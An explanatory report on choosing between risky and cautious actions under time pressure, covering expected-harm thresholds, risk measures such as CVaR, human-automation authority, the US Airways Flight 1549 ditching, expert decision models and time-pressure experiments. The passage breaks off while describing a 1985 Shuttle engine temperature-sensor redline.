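# Risky or cautious action under time pressure: how operators and autonomous systems choose

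## The choice and how it can be weighed

Pilots, flight controllers, drivers and the computers that assist or replace them sometimes have seconds or minutes to choose between a dangerous action that could end an emergency and a careful one that might leave part of it unsolved. Doctors, engineers and philosophers have studied how to make such choices well. Most of their methods build on a little arithmetic, and one invented example can illustrate nearly all of it.

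An alarm in a chemical plant indicates that a reactor vessel is overheating. The operator (in this report, the person responsible at the time) can flood the vessel with cold water, which would end the emergency unless the sudden cold cracks the hot steel. Or the operator can shut the plant down and vent the hot gas through a stack, which would save the vessel but send some toxic gas over nearby houses.

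Flooding is the risky option because it could end the danger but could also cause serious harm. Venting is the cautious option because it is meant to limit harm, as stopping, retreating and shutting down usually are. A cautious action can still be dangerous. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes the flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If an engine developed a fault during a critical burn, continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle. Halting before the Shuttle reached its target speed could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or make them miss a chance to re-enter the atmosphere.

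Each option has a time budget, the time left before it stops being available. Suppose the heat will jam the vent valve 30 seconds after the alarm. Until then, venting is also a fallback, which the operator can still use if the chosen action fails, for example because the water valve sticks. That moment is the fallback's point of no return.

### The threshold

Let the cautious option have an expected harm C, which means each harm it might do, multiplied by its probability, all added together. Let the risky option do harm L when it fails and none when it works, and let p be its chance of failing. Its expected harm is then p × L, and the risk is worth taking only when p × L is smaller than C. Dividing by L gives the rule:

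p < C / L

If venting does harm 10 and a cracked vessel does harm 100, flooding is the better choice when the chance that it cracks the vessel is below 10%. Only the ratio of the two harms matters. With a 4% chance of a crack, flooding does an average harm of 4, against 10 for venting, so the operator should flood. About one such flood in 25 will still crack the vessel. That wouldn't make the decision a bad one, but people who know the result tend to judge the choice by it (outcome bias) and to think they would have seen it coming (hindsight bias).

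A lot of disagreement about particular emergencies is disagreement about C. Someone who thinks the vented gas is nearly harmless, and puts C at 1, should refuse any flood with more than a 1% chance of cracking the vessel. Fallbacks raise the acceptable risk by making failure less harmful. If C were 10 and half of all failed floods left the vessel intact and the vent working, the average loss from a failure would be 55 (half the time 10, half the time 100), and the highest acceptable chance of failure would rise from 10% to about 18%.

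### What waiting costs

Suppose the vessel is heating up, so the chance that flooding will crack it starts at 4% and rises by one percentage point a second. It reaches the 10% limit after 6 seconds. At second 10, the operator could still flood the vessel, but venting would be better. At second 30, the vent valve jams. At second 31, flooding has a 35% chance of cracking the vessel, but it is again the best option because the alternative is now to let the vessel burst. The limit depends on which other options remain, and these can change abruptly.

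*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) calls these two kinds of time pressure "urgency" and "deadline" contexts. In an urgency context, the loss grows steadily with delay, as the chance of a crack does. In a deadline context, delay causes little or no loss up to some moment and a great deal after it, as with the valve.

Operators usually wait because the alarm might be false. Suppose a second thermometer takes 3 seconds to show for certain whether the vessel is overheating. Flooding at once carries an average loss of 4 whether or not the alarm is real, since cold water can crack a healthy vessel too. An operator who checks first loses nothing if the alarm is false, because the vessel doesn't need flooding. If the alarm is real, the operator floods 3 seconds late, when the chance of a crack is 7% and the average loss is 7. The average loss from checking is therefore 7 times the chance that the alarm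 is real, which is less than 4 only if that chance is below 4/7, or about 57%.

A one-second check would be worthwhile above 20%, and a six-second check above 60%. For longer checks, the threshold stays at 60% as long as the vent works, because an operator who has waited too long to flood can still vent, at a loss of 10. A fallback is useful in large part because it limits how much can be lost by checking first.

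Checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose the second thermometer misses 5% of real emergencies, and an ignored emergency does 100 units of harm. When the alarm is real, the expected harm from checking is then 95% of 7 plus 5% of 100, or 11.65. The break-even chance of a false alarm rises from 43% to about 66%. In this example, the check's small error rate adds more expected harm than the three-second delay.

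Medicine has a standard version of this three-way choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two threshold probabilities for a doctor who can withhold treatment, run a test, or treat without testing. Below the lower threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify a test. The doctor should test between the two thresholds and treat without testing above the upper one. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and danger and on the treatment's benefits and risks. The plant operator faces the same kind of choice if checking itself does harm. If reading the (perfect) thermometer distracted the operator enough to do harm 0.5, the operator should ignore alarms with less than about a 0.5% chance of being real, check those between 0.5% and 50%, and flood at once above that.

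A computer can do this weighing while it is still calculating. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, a paper from the early 1990s, described Protos, an experimental program for emergency medicine. Protos repeatedly narrowed its estimate of the probability that a patient had a disease. Before each further step, it compared the expected benefit of a better estimate with the expected harm from the delay, and it stopped when the benefit no longer exceeded the harm. To measure that harm, the researchers asked an emergency physician to express it as an equivalent risk of immediate, painless death, in units of one in a million.

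In one example, the patient had either a life-threatening respiratory condition that called for dangerous ventilation therapy or a minor reaction that would mostly clear up by itself. The therapy lost value quickly with delay, so the probability of severe disease needed to justify it kept rising. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy. When the researchers made the therapy lose value more slowly, Protos went on for 40 seconds, long enough to prove that withholding it was better across the remaining range of uncertainty. A complete calculation later also supported the 20-second answer, though Horvitz and Rutledge point out that this won't always happen. These were simplified cases run on small models, but they show that a system can compute how long to deliberate if someone has already specified how delay reduces the value of acting.

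People lose time when they read instruments. Horvitz and Barry weighed the minutes that flight engineers spent on crowded screens against the value of what the engineers learned, and worked on displays that would show more detail only where it could change the decision. For a long series of act-or-wait choices, engineers often use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last moment.

### Rules other than the lowest average

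The reasoning so far has aimed to minimise average harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the general form of this idea, maximising expected utility, as the prevailing theory of rational choice, and lists aversion to risk as one of the four main challenges to it. One old argument for minimising average harm is that it gives the best results in the long run. That argument is fairly strong for a carmaker whose vehicles will meet the same hazard a million times, but weaker for a plant operator who will face one overheating vessel in a career.

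Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that few people would ride in a self-driving car if assured only that it doesn't crash on average. Planning for the worst case is no better, because a car that must never crash could never drive. Engineers therefore look for a rule between these extremes, and two are common.

The simpler method is to cap the probability of disaster, which engineers call a chance constraint. The designer says what counts as a disaster, sets the highest acceptable probability for it, and picks the best option that stays under the cap. For example, *Chance-Constrained Control for Safe Spacecraft Autonomy* (Oguri, 2024) describes how to plan spacecraft paths that are safe to a confidence level the user chooses, such as 99.9%.

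The other is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The designer picks a fraction, say the worst 5% of outcomes, and compares options by the average harm within that fraction.

Both can reverse the choice in the plant. The table compares the flood at the moment of the alarm with two versions of venting that have the same average harm.

| Option | Average harm | Chance of harm of 50 or more | Average of the worst 5% |
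|---|---|---|---|
| Flood: 4% chance of harm 100 | 4 | 4% | 80 |
| Vent, reliable: certain harm of 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Vent, unreliable: 10% chance of harm 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 |

Flooding has a lower average harm than the reliable vent. But a 1% cap on the chance of harm of 50 or more rules out flooding, so the operator vents. CVaR also ranks venting as better. The worst 5% of floods consists of the 4% that crack the vessel and 1% that do no harm, so the average harm in that group is 80, compared with 10 for venting.

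Against the unreliable vent, CVaR now favours flooding, 80 to 100. The cap rules out both options, so the operator has no answer unless the designer has added a further rule, such as "then take the lowest chance of disaster". A risk-averse rule therefore favours whichever option has the milder bad outcomes, which is sometimes the one that looks reckless rather than the cautious one.

Worse, caps ignore how severe an outcome is once it counts as a disaster. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this with value at risk, a measure closely related to a cap. It is the level of harm that an option exceeds with no more than a chosen probability. In their example, one option leads to harm of 1, 2 or 3, and the other to harm of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% in each case. At the 30% level, the value at risk is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot following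 this measure would choose the second despite its 20% chance of catastrophe. CVaR avoids this mistake. Majumdar and Pavone still consider caps reasonable for yes-or-no events such as a collision, where severity matters less.

Majumdar and Pavone also show that a homemade rule can select the worse of two controllers. The rule adds the variance of the costs to their average, to penalise unpredictability. If one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same circumstances, the rule selects the second, although its cost is never lower and is sometimes higher. CVaR passes this test and the five others that Majumdar and Pavone propose for a sensible measure of risk. In 2014, the Basel Committee of bank regulators had already replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists CVaR among the measures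 with the mathematical properties that roboticists want.

CVaR has weaknesses too. Someone must choose what fraction of the worst outcomes to average, and that choice can change which option ranks first. Averaged over the worst half of outcomes, flooding scores 8 and again beats the reliable vent. The ranking switches at 40%. CVaR's judgments can also be inconsistent over time. Majumdar and Pavone construct a plan that looks unacceptable at the start but acceptable one step later, however the first step turns out. This is awkward for a machine that reassesses its plan every second. Applying CVaR one step at a time removes the inconsistency but gives a number that is hard to interpret.

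Someone who defends using averages can reply that none of this is necessary, because a society that dreads cracked vessels should assign them more harm. If L is set to 300, the limit falls to 3.3%, which rules out the flood. This works in any single case, but Majumdar and Pavone worry that designers who keep adjusting the harm values until the behaviour looks right can end up with a robot that acts irrationally in situations they didn't check.

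### Sharing the decision with a machine

Suppose the plant has a computer that can work all this out. It could recommend flooding and wait for the operator to press the button. It could announce that it will flood in three seconds unless the operator cancels. Or it could flood immediately.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a well-known scale on which these arrangements are steps towards more machine authority. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the scale hides a difference in kind. If a person must approve an action, nothing happens without them, but if they can only veto it, the action goes ahead unless they intervene. When the operator is confused, absent or frozen and does not respond, there is no flood under the first arrangement and a flood under the second. The designer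 therefore has to ask whether it is worse to flood by mistake or to fail to flood when needed.

Waiting for a person also takes time. If the operator takes three seconds to respond, the chance of a crack rises from 4% to 7%, as it did with the thermometer check, so the pause is worthwhile only if the operator catches enough false alarms. Some systems leave no time for a pause. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives airbags, anti-lock brakes and implanted defibrillators as examples, and says they need extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use. People can still influence such systems beforehand. Baum and Laux point out that nobody can correct an automatic emergency brake in the moment, but someone can adjust its sensitivity in advance.

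A manual override may be of little use if pilots don't know when or how to use it. Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic flight-control system out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. Machines can also override people. On many jets, the pilot cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the aircraft is on the ground.

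Programmers who use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, mix these arrangements within one job. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of the instructions that govern such agents' repeated work and found a human approval step in 36% of them, mostly where an action was destructive, involved money or affected live or outside systems. It recommends requiring human approval for irreversible steps but not for routine ones. In the plant, the computer would read the thermometers without approval but ask an operator before acting on the water.

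### What the numbers leave out

The example gave the chance of a crack as 4%, but real operators rarely have such a figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes that probabilities are fully known mostly in textbook cases with dice and coins, and that people make almost all actual decisions without them. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) adds that an exact number from an expert doesn't remove the uncertainty, since experts make mistakes and a sensible person allows for that.

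Because of this, the threshold rule may not settle the choice. If the chance of a crack is between 4% and 15%, the 10% limit falls inside the range. An operator who takes the midpoint, 9.5%, should flood, while one who plans for the worst case, 15%, should vent. Planning for the worst plausible probability is a respectable, well-studied method, but someone has to decide which probabilities are plausible, and under time pressure that will mostly be a guess someone else made earlier.

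The sums also count harm the same whoever suffers it. A cracked vessel would injure workers who are paid to be at the plant, while vented gas would drift over neighbours who never agreed to the risk. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from the position that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override it. On that view, the neighbours' 10 and the workers' 10 are not interchangeable. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes first asking who is exposed, who benefits, and who decides. One person may fill all three roles, as a test pilot nearly does, but the neighbours are only exposed.

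Risk acceptance is a decision to go ahead despite a known danger, made by someone with the authority to do so. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) make one named individual, never a committee, accountable for each decision. When people are in danger, their supervisors and an official spokesperson for them, such as the astronauts' representative, must formally consent. The NASA Administrator consents on behalf of the general public, who are not asked themselves. NASA's safety policy (2022) also authorises employees to refuse work if they consider its risk of death or serious injury to them unacceptable.

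No one can complete this paperwork in six seconds. When there is so little time, whoever wrote the emergency procedure or set the software's threshold has already accepted the risk, perhaps years earlier, on behalf of an operator and neighbours they may never have met.

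## US Airways Flight 1549: turn back or land on the river

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board flew into a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The risky option for the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, was to try to glide back to a runway. Reaching one would end the emergency, but a crash short of it could kill everyone on board and people on the ground. The cautious option was to land on the Hudson River, which would damage the aircraft and probably injure people but left much more room for error. He chose the river, and everyone survived.

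The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the flight in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The plane struck the geese at 2,818 feet above the ground, about 4.5 miles from LaGuardia and 9.5 miles from Teterboro, a smaller airport in New Jersey. Times in the table are in seconds from the strike.

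| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | Sullenberger notices both engines slowing down |
| 10 | He starts the auxiliary power unit, a small backup generator |
| 12 | He takes over the controls from the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles |
| 17 | He calls for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 22 | He starts a mayday call saying they are turning back to LaGuardia |
| 39 | Skiles starts reading the checklist aloud |
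| 54 | The air traffic controller offers LaGuardia's runway 13 |
| 59 | Sullenberger declines: "we may end up in the Hudson" |
| 84 | He declines runway 31 |
| 99 | Offered runway 4, he doubts they can reach any runway and asks about Teterboro |
| 112 | He agrees to try Teterboro |
| 120 | He tells the passengers to brace for impact |
| 134 | He rejects Teterboro, and three seconds later says they will be in the Hudson |
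| 212 | The aircraft touches down on the river |

LaGuardia was close, but the aircraft was flying away from it, and turning back without engine thrust would use up height. Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, estimate that an A320 glides 17.25 feet forward for each foot it descends. In a turn, the wings tilt, so less of their lift holds the aircraft up and it glides a shorter distance for each foot of descent. They estimate that an A320 loses about 1,600 feet in a half-turn at a 30-degree bank and about 1,200 feet at 45 degrees. The aircraft never got higher than about 3,060 feet. Teterboro needed less turning, but it was roughly at the limit of the gliding range even at the moment of the bird strike.

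The crew could see their height, speed and the landmarks outside, but they had no figure for how far the aircraft would glide and didn't know whether the engines would recover. The left engine's fan was still turning at about a third of full speed, and 74 seconds after the strike Sullenberger remarked that it was "coming back up a little bit". But the geese had wrecked the insides of both engines. According to *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, a list of the NTSB's conclusions published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the crew would not have spent time trying to restart them if the engines' electronics had been able to report the damage.

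Sullenberger explained his decision at a public hearing, in testimony that Atkins (2010) quotes in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*. He looked out of the left window, judged the distance back to LaGuardia against his height and speed, and decided that he "couldn't afford to be wrong". Turning towards LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options". He would have had to give up the river, his fallback, before he knew whether he could reach the runway. His first left turn had kept both the river and LaGuardia open to him for a while. The controller then gave him a heading that, as Atkins notes, led partly away from LaGuardia.

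### The checklist

Skiles had 37 hours of experience on the A320 and had just finished training on it. The recent training helped him remember that a double engine failure was one of six emergencies for which pilots should go straight to the printed handbook rather than follow the cockpit display. He already had the checklist out when Sullenberger asked for it.

The checklist the crew used was wrong for the situation, though the handbook had nothing better. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time, and hadn't considered a version for low altitude. It was three pages long, and the instructions for landing on water were in the last of its three parts. One early step was to reach 300 knots so that the airflow could help restart the engines. The aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike and was too low to dive for more speed.

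The crew completed nine of the fifteen steps in the first part of the checklist and none in the other two parts, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214, US Airways Flight 1549, N106US*. Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds of the flight's last three and a half minutes trying to restart engines that could not be restarted.

Starting the auxiliary power unit was the eleventh step on the printed checklist, and Sullenberger would not have reached it if he had followed the steps in order. He started it from memory within ten seconds, which the NTSB considers critical to the outcome.

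### What the automation did

On an A320, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. In their normal mode, the computers block any command that would take the aircraft outside set limits (Airbus calls these flight-envelope protections). One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it suddenly loses lift. On Flight 1549, the auxiliary power unit kept the computers in normal mode.

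Just before touching down, a pilot pulls the nose up to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. Sullenberger began pulling back at about 100 feet and had the stick against its rear stop for the last two seconds. But the aircraft's angle-of-attack protection, active since 150 feet because the aircraft was flying too slowly, weakened his commands. The aircraft hit the water at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below the limit of 17.5. Neither pilot knew that the protection could weaken commands in this way, because Airbus's training didn't cover it.

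It's hard to say whether the protection helped or hurt in those last seconds. It let Sullenberger pull back as hard as he liked without risking a stall 50 feet above the river, but it also left about 3.5 degrees of angle of attack unused during a hard landing. The NTSB emphasizes the low speed more, since that had brought the aircraft into the protected range. Sullenberger believed he was holding a safe margin above the stall, but for the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the minimum speed for that margin.

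The aircraft had a spoken warning for low speed, but the crew probably didn't hear it because Airbus had given priority to alerts from the ground-proximity system, which warns pilots that they are about to fly into terrain. That system issued 15 alerts during the descent, all of them a nuisance to a crew landing on a river on purpose. A separate checklist for landing on water included a step for switching them off, but the one Skiles was reading did not. The crew also heard a collision warning about a helicopter and a wind-shear warning with the instruction to "go around", meaning to climb away and try the landing again, which the aircraft couldn't do without engine power.

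Nothing on board worked out which runways were within gliding range, although the computers held most of the data needed to do it.

### Could the aircraft have reached a runway?

In April 2009, the NTSB took a group that included Airbus, the airline and the pilots' union to Airbus's training centre in Toulouse to find out. They programmed a simulator with the day's wind, temperature and aircraft weight, and started each run shortly before the engines failed. The pilots knew the engines would fail and turned for an airport immediately. The investigators discarded five of the 20 runs because of bad data or simulator faults. The results of the other 15 were as follows.

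| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back for runway 13, and the landing failed.

The NTSB describes the 35 seconds as an allowance for recognising how much thrust the engines had lost and deciding what to do. It doesn't say why it chose 35. The figure is plausible for this crew because Sullenberger announced a return after 22 seconds and ruled out runway 13 after 59.

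The single delayed run shows very little about the effect of the delay. Two of the seven immediate turns to runway 13 also failed, so one failure would be unsurprising even if the delay had made no difference. The sample of 15 immediate turns is also small. If they were independent trials, their 53% success rate would be compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 79%. They also came from a few pilots who had been briefed on the manoeuvre.

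Glide path calculations give firmer evidence about the delay. Atkins ran a flight-planning program, written years before the accident, on the aircraft's recorded positions at four-second intervals. It found a path to LaGuardia from the first three positions but none from the fourth. Paul and colleagues did a similar analysis with their own program and found that LaGuardia was within reach until 28 seconds after the strike, or 36 seconds if the left engine's remaining power extended the glide to 19 feet forward for each foot of height lost.

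Atkins's 12-second limit is measured from the aircraft's highest point rather than from the strike, which makes it look much tighter. Atkins's last successful position has the same coordinates as the 28-second position in the other study. Both programs therefore put LaGuardia out of reach at the same time, but they differ on which runway was the last one available.

The last chance to turn back to LaGuardia came roughly 28 to 36 seconds after the strike, so a 35-second delay was at or beyond the limit. Skiles hadn't read out the first checklist item by then, and the controller's offer of runway 13 came about 20 seconds too late.

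Paul and colleagues conclude that the aircraft need not have landed on water if the pilots had had this information. Atkins's program produces a landing plan in under a second, and Atkins proposes showing it to the pilot, who could accept or reject it. This would have been a real improvement on judging by eye. But "reachable" in these studies means that a path exists for someone who flies it exactly. The last paths that Paul and colleagues found needed 45-degree turns, and their study leaves for future work how likely a pilot is to succeed given errors, wind and uncertain thrust.

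The threshold rule from the plant example shows how much that probability matters. Suppose a failed return kills all 155 people on board and a successful one kills nobody. If the chance of failure is 2 in 7, as in the immediate turns to runway 13, turning back kills an average of 44 people. The river is then the better choice unless the pilot expects a water landing to kill more than 44. At the overall failure rate of 7 in 15, the threshold rises to 72 deaths. Neither figure counts deaths on the ground, and the NTSB notes that a direct return would have crossed densely populated Manhattan. They also assume that the crew turned back instantly, which no real crew could have done.

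### How safe was the river?

The outcome of landing on the river was uncertain too. When the regulator certified the A320 for landing on water, it assumed the aircraft would touch down gently and stay mostly intact, but nobody had checked whether pilots could land that gently without engine power.

The NTSB's group tried the water landing in the simulator, starting at 1,500 feet and 200 knots with three different wing settings and aiming to descend at half a degree below horizontal. In 11 of the 12 usable runs, the aircraft came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The exception was flown by an Airbus test pilot, who approached fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and slowed until the aircraft settled. Sullenberger came down at 3.4 degrees, about as steeply as the worst of the simulated attempts, and his aircraft was sinking at 12.5 feet per second, while certification had assumed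 3.5.

The impact tore open the rear of the fuselage, and incoming water made the rear exits and their rafts unusable. One flight attendant and four passengers were seriously injured. Several factors outside the crew's control kept the toll that low. The landing was in daylight, and although the water was 41°F (5°C), the first ferry arrived within about three minutes. The aircraft was also equipped for long flights over water, although this route didn't require it, and about 64 people used its forward slides as rafts.

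The NTSB concluded that landing on the river "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reports that Airbus told the board a return to runway 13 had been "technically feasible" but that the river seemed "the most appropriate decision". These positions are compatible because Airbus was describing the aircraft's capability, while the NTSB was considering what a crew could do with it.

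The NTSB's conclusion is probably right, but the glide calculations support it better than the one delayed run does. They show that by the time the crew understood their situation, a return had little or no chance of succeeding. The simulated water landings measured the angle of descent and not survival, so the evidence that a river landing was survivable comes largely from everyone having survived this one, and an estimate based on a single good result is open to outcome bias.

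To land on the river, Sullenberger didn't need to know exactly how far the plane could glide. A runway landing would fail if he arrived slightly too low, but the river was several miles long, so it mattered much less where he came down. That made the river a reasonable choice even for a pilot who expected a water landing to go fairly badly.

Sullenberger also accepted the risk for everyone else on board. The controller could only suggest runways, and the passengers learned that something was badly wrong when he told them to brace. At 190 seconds after the bird strike, he asked Skiles, "got any ideas?" and Skiles answered, "actually not."

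### How experts decide in seconds

The pilots made their decision without multiplying the probability of each outcome by its harm. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco studied how experienced people make decisions without such calculations. They interviewed commanders who direct firefighters at the scene of a fire. Each interview covered one unusual incident that had demanded expertise. Across the interviews, the researchers examined 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently.

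In fewer than 12% of these decisions did Klein and colleagues find any sign that the commander had compared two or more options side by side. In over 80%, the commander had recognised the situation as typical of a familiar kind and had taken the action that was typical for it. They called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. In its developed form, it has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the type of situation. Recognition brings with it the cues worth watching, what should happen next, what is achievable and the usual response.
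2. If the situation isn't familiar, or something unexpected happens, the commander looks for more information and reconsiders what kind of situation it is.
3. The commander imagines carrying out the usual response and looks for ways in which it could go wrong.
4. If it seems to work, the commander does it. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and if adjusting doesn't help, moves on to the next most typical response and imagines that.

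The commander looks for the first option that will work, not the best one. This is fast because the search usually ends after one option, but the commander may never consider a better option that would have come up later.

The figures depend on what commanders remembered and could put into words. Someone who rejected an alternative in half a second might not recall it later. Counting how often people used recognition also doesn't show how often it led to a good decision.

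Sullenberger's account fits the later steps well. He tested options one at a time rather than ranking them. He considered LaGuardia, imagined the turn and the glide, and rejected it, then did the same with Teterboro, which left the river. His account fits the first step less well, because neither he nor Skiles had ever practised this emergency. US Airways trained its pilots for a double engine failure at 25,000 feet, and in the simulator at least one engine always restarted. Sullenberger was also concerned about making an irrevocable choice, so he considered not only whether a plan would work but what would be left if it failed.

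Skiles is the clearer example of recognition. Because of his recent training, he knew at once what kind of failure he had and which checklist page to turn to, but that page was written for an aircraft four miles higher.

### Staying with a plan too long

Aviation psychologists call it a plan-continuation error when someone continues with a plan after changed conditions have made it a bad one. Typically, a crew continues an approach into worsening weather when it should climb away or land elsewhere. The signs of trouble often arrive gradually, the plan has usually worked before, and a busy crew has little attention left to question it.

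Deciding by recognition may make people more vulnerable to this error. A commander who acts on the first workable option has no second option to compare it with when things change. In Klein's model, a failed expectation should prompt the commander to think again, but this safeguard works only if the commander notices the failure. The NTSB cites research showing that stress narrows attention to whatever seems most threatening.

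Checklists can cause the same problem. The NTSB warns that crews get "stuck" in them and complete steps that no longer suit the emergency, such as restarting engines. The crew of Swissair Flight 111, which crashed in 1998, had about 20 minutes between detecting a fire and hitting the sea, but the checklist they were trying to use would have taken 20 to 30 minutes. A NASA representative at the Flight 1549 hearing suggested building exits into checklists, such as an instruction to skip to a later step if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet. The people who write the checklist would then decide in advance when to abandon a plan, instead of leaving that decision to a busy crew.

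Sullenberger was quick to abandon plans that wouldn't work. He announced a return to LaGuardia and dropped it within 40 seconds, then agreed to try Teterboro and dropped that within 22 seconds. It probably helped that he had Skiles handle the engines while he flew and looked for somewhere to land. The restart attempts therefore didn't delay the choice of landing site.

The term "plan-continuation error" should be used with some care, because investigators look for these errors in accidents and seldom investigate crews that pressed on in the same conditions and landed safely. It is also easy to see when a crew should have changed course once you know how the flight ended.

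### Does time pressure make people reckless?

Economists have tested how time pressure affects risk-taking by using gambles, where they can control both the odds and the clock. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) gave 176 students in Amsterdam a series of choices between two lotteries. Some students had 60 seconds for each choice and others had four. A student who ran out of time got the worst possible result of that choice. In a typical choice about gains, the student could take €10 for certain or an even chance of €20. In a choice about losses, the student could lose €10 for certain or take an even chance of losing €20.

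When the two options had the same average outcome, time pressure barely changed choices about gains. Students took the certain amount 74% of the time without pressure and 72% with it. Time pressure made them more cautious about losses, and the share who took the certain loss rose from 47% to 60%.

In gambles that mixed gains and losses, students under time pressure more often avoided a lottery with one conspicuous loss, even when its average was better. They also more often chose a lottery with one conspicuous gain, even when its average was worse. In one such choice, the first lottery lost the student either €11 or €14, while the second carried an 85% chance of losing €17 and a 15% chance of winning €8. The researchers suggest that people in a hurry pay more attention to the overall chance of at least breaking even. Showing students each lottery's average value led them to choose the better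 average more often in these gambles, with or without time pressure.

The published article, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), adds a second experiment and reports the same pattern: no effect for gains, more caution for losses, and both effects at once for mixed gambles.

Later work doesn't all agree. In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, Kirchler and colleagues (2017) ran experiments with more than 1,700 people in three countries and found that those who had to answer within seven seconds took more risks with losses, not fewer. Their comparison group had to wait before answering, whereas the Amsterdam students just had plenty of time, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the conflicting results give no dependable rule for whether time pressure makes people facing a loss take more risks or fewer.

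The captain of Flight 1549 had to choose between a near-certain moderate loss on the river and turning back to LaGuardia, which could end in no loss or an enormous one. The Amsterdam result would predict that a hurried captain chooses the river, and the 2017 result would predict that a hurried captain is more tempted to turn back, though neither prediction deserves much confidence.

One reason is that the people in the experiments differ from airline captains. *Risk time pressure and selection effects* explains that researchers assign people to time pressure at random to isolate its effect, but pilots choose their job, and airlines select and train them. Sullenberger had nearly 20,000 hours of flying experience, whereas a student seeing a particular lottery for the first time has no experience that would help them recognise it.

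The tasks differ even more. The students could read the exact odds off a screen, and the lotteries stayed the same until the deadline. The pilots' main difficulty was estimating the odds, which got worse with every second they spent doing so. Sullenberger said he wanted to be sure of reaching the runway before he turned, but it was out of reach by the time anyone could have been sure. The experiments measure how much risk people want to take when they know the odds.

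## Spaceflight: overruling the cautious rule on Challenger and Starliner

The crew of Flight 1549 had under four minutes to find out that the Airbus checklist they were using was written for a different emergency. Space agencies can also face emergencies that their procedures don't fit, but they have longer to prepare. Before each mission, NASA's flight controllers, who monitor the spacecraft from the ground, agree on flight rules, which are decisions written in advance for use when a given failure occurs. One rule might forbid a capsule from approaching a space station after it loses certain thrusters.

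Many flight rules and many of a spacecraft's automatic protections require the cautious option, such as backing away. Controllers set such a protection aside during a Space Shuttle launch in 1985 and a docking in 2024 because retreat had become dangerous too. Both crews survived, though one good outcome is weak evidence that a decision was right.

In NASA's podcast *Crew Flight Test* (2024), recorded three months before launch, Mike Lammers and Ed Van Cise, two of the flight directors for the 2024 mission, described how they prepared for it. In 2016 they had no simulator, so they drew about six boxes for the stages of the flight and asked what they would do if something broke in each one. Their first simulator could reproduce about three faults. By 2024 they were worrying about combinations of four or five failures that would probably never happen but could kill the crew.

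Instructors also tested the rules themselves. Just before the team had to decide whether to proceed, the instructors would disable equipment that the rules required. The team would then argue about whether the equipment was essential or whether someone had required it because the rule was easy to write. Controllers who have had that argument know why a rule exists, so they can more easily notice when the reason no longer applies.

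### Challenger's temperature sensors

The Shuttle Challenger took off from Florida on 29 July 1985 with seven people and a set of telescopes on board, six months before it was destroyed during another launch. Each of its three main engines had a high-pressure fuel pump powered by a hot-gas turbine. An overheating pump could make the engine explode, so a computer on each engine monitored the gas temperature and shut the engine down if the temperature passed a limit called the redline.

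Each engine had two sensors for this purpose, thin platinum wires whose electrical resistance rises with heat. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in its staff newsletter, explains that the computer took a reading every second and acted only after three in a row were above the redline. The readings also had to be plausible, because a broken wire gives absurd ones. NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) puts the limit for a plausible reading at 2,900 degrees Rankine, about 1,340°C.

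The three-reading test filters out momentary glitches well. If a sensor gave a falsely high reading one time in a hundred, at random, it would give three in a row about one time in a million. But a sensor that is slowly failing gives nearly the same wrong reading every second, so taking three readings hardly helps. It can also pass the plausibility test if its reading drifts above the redline but stays within the plausible range.

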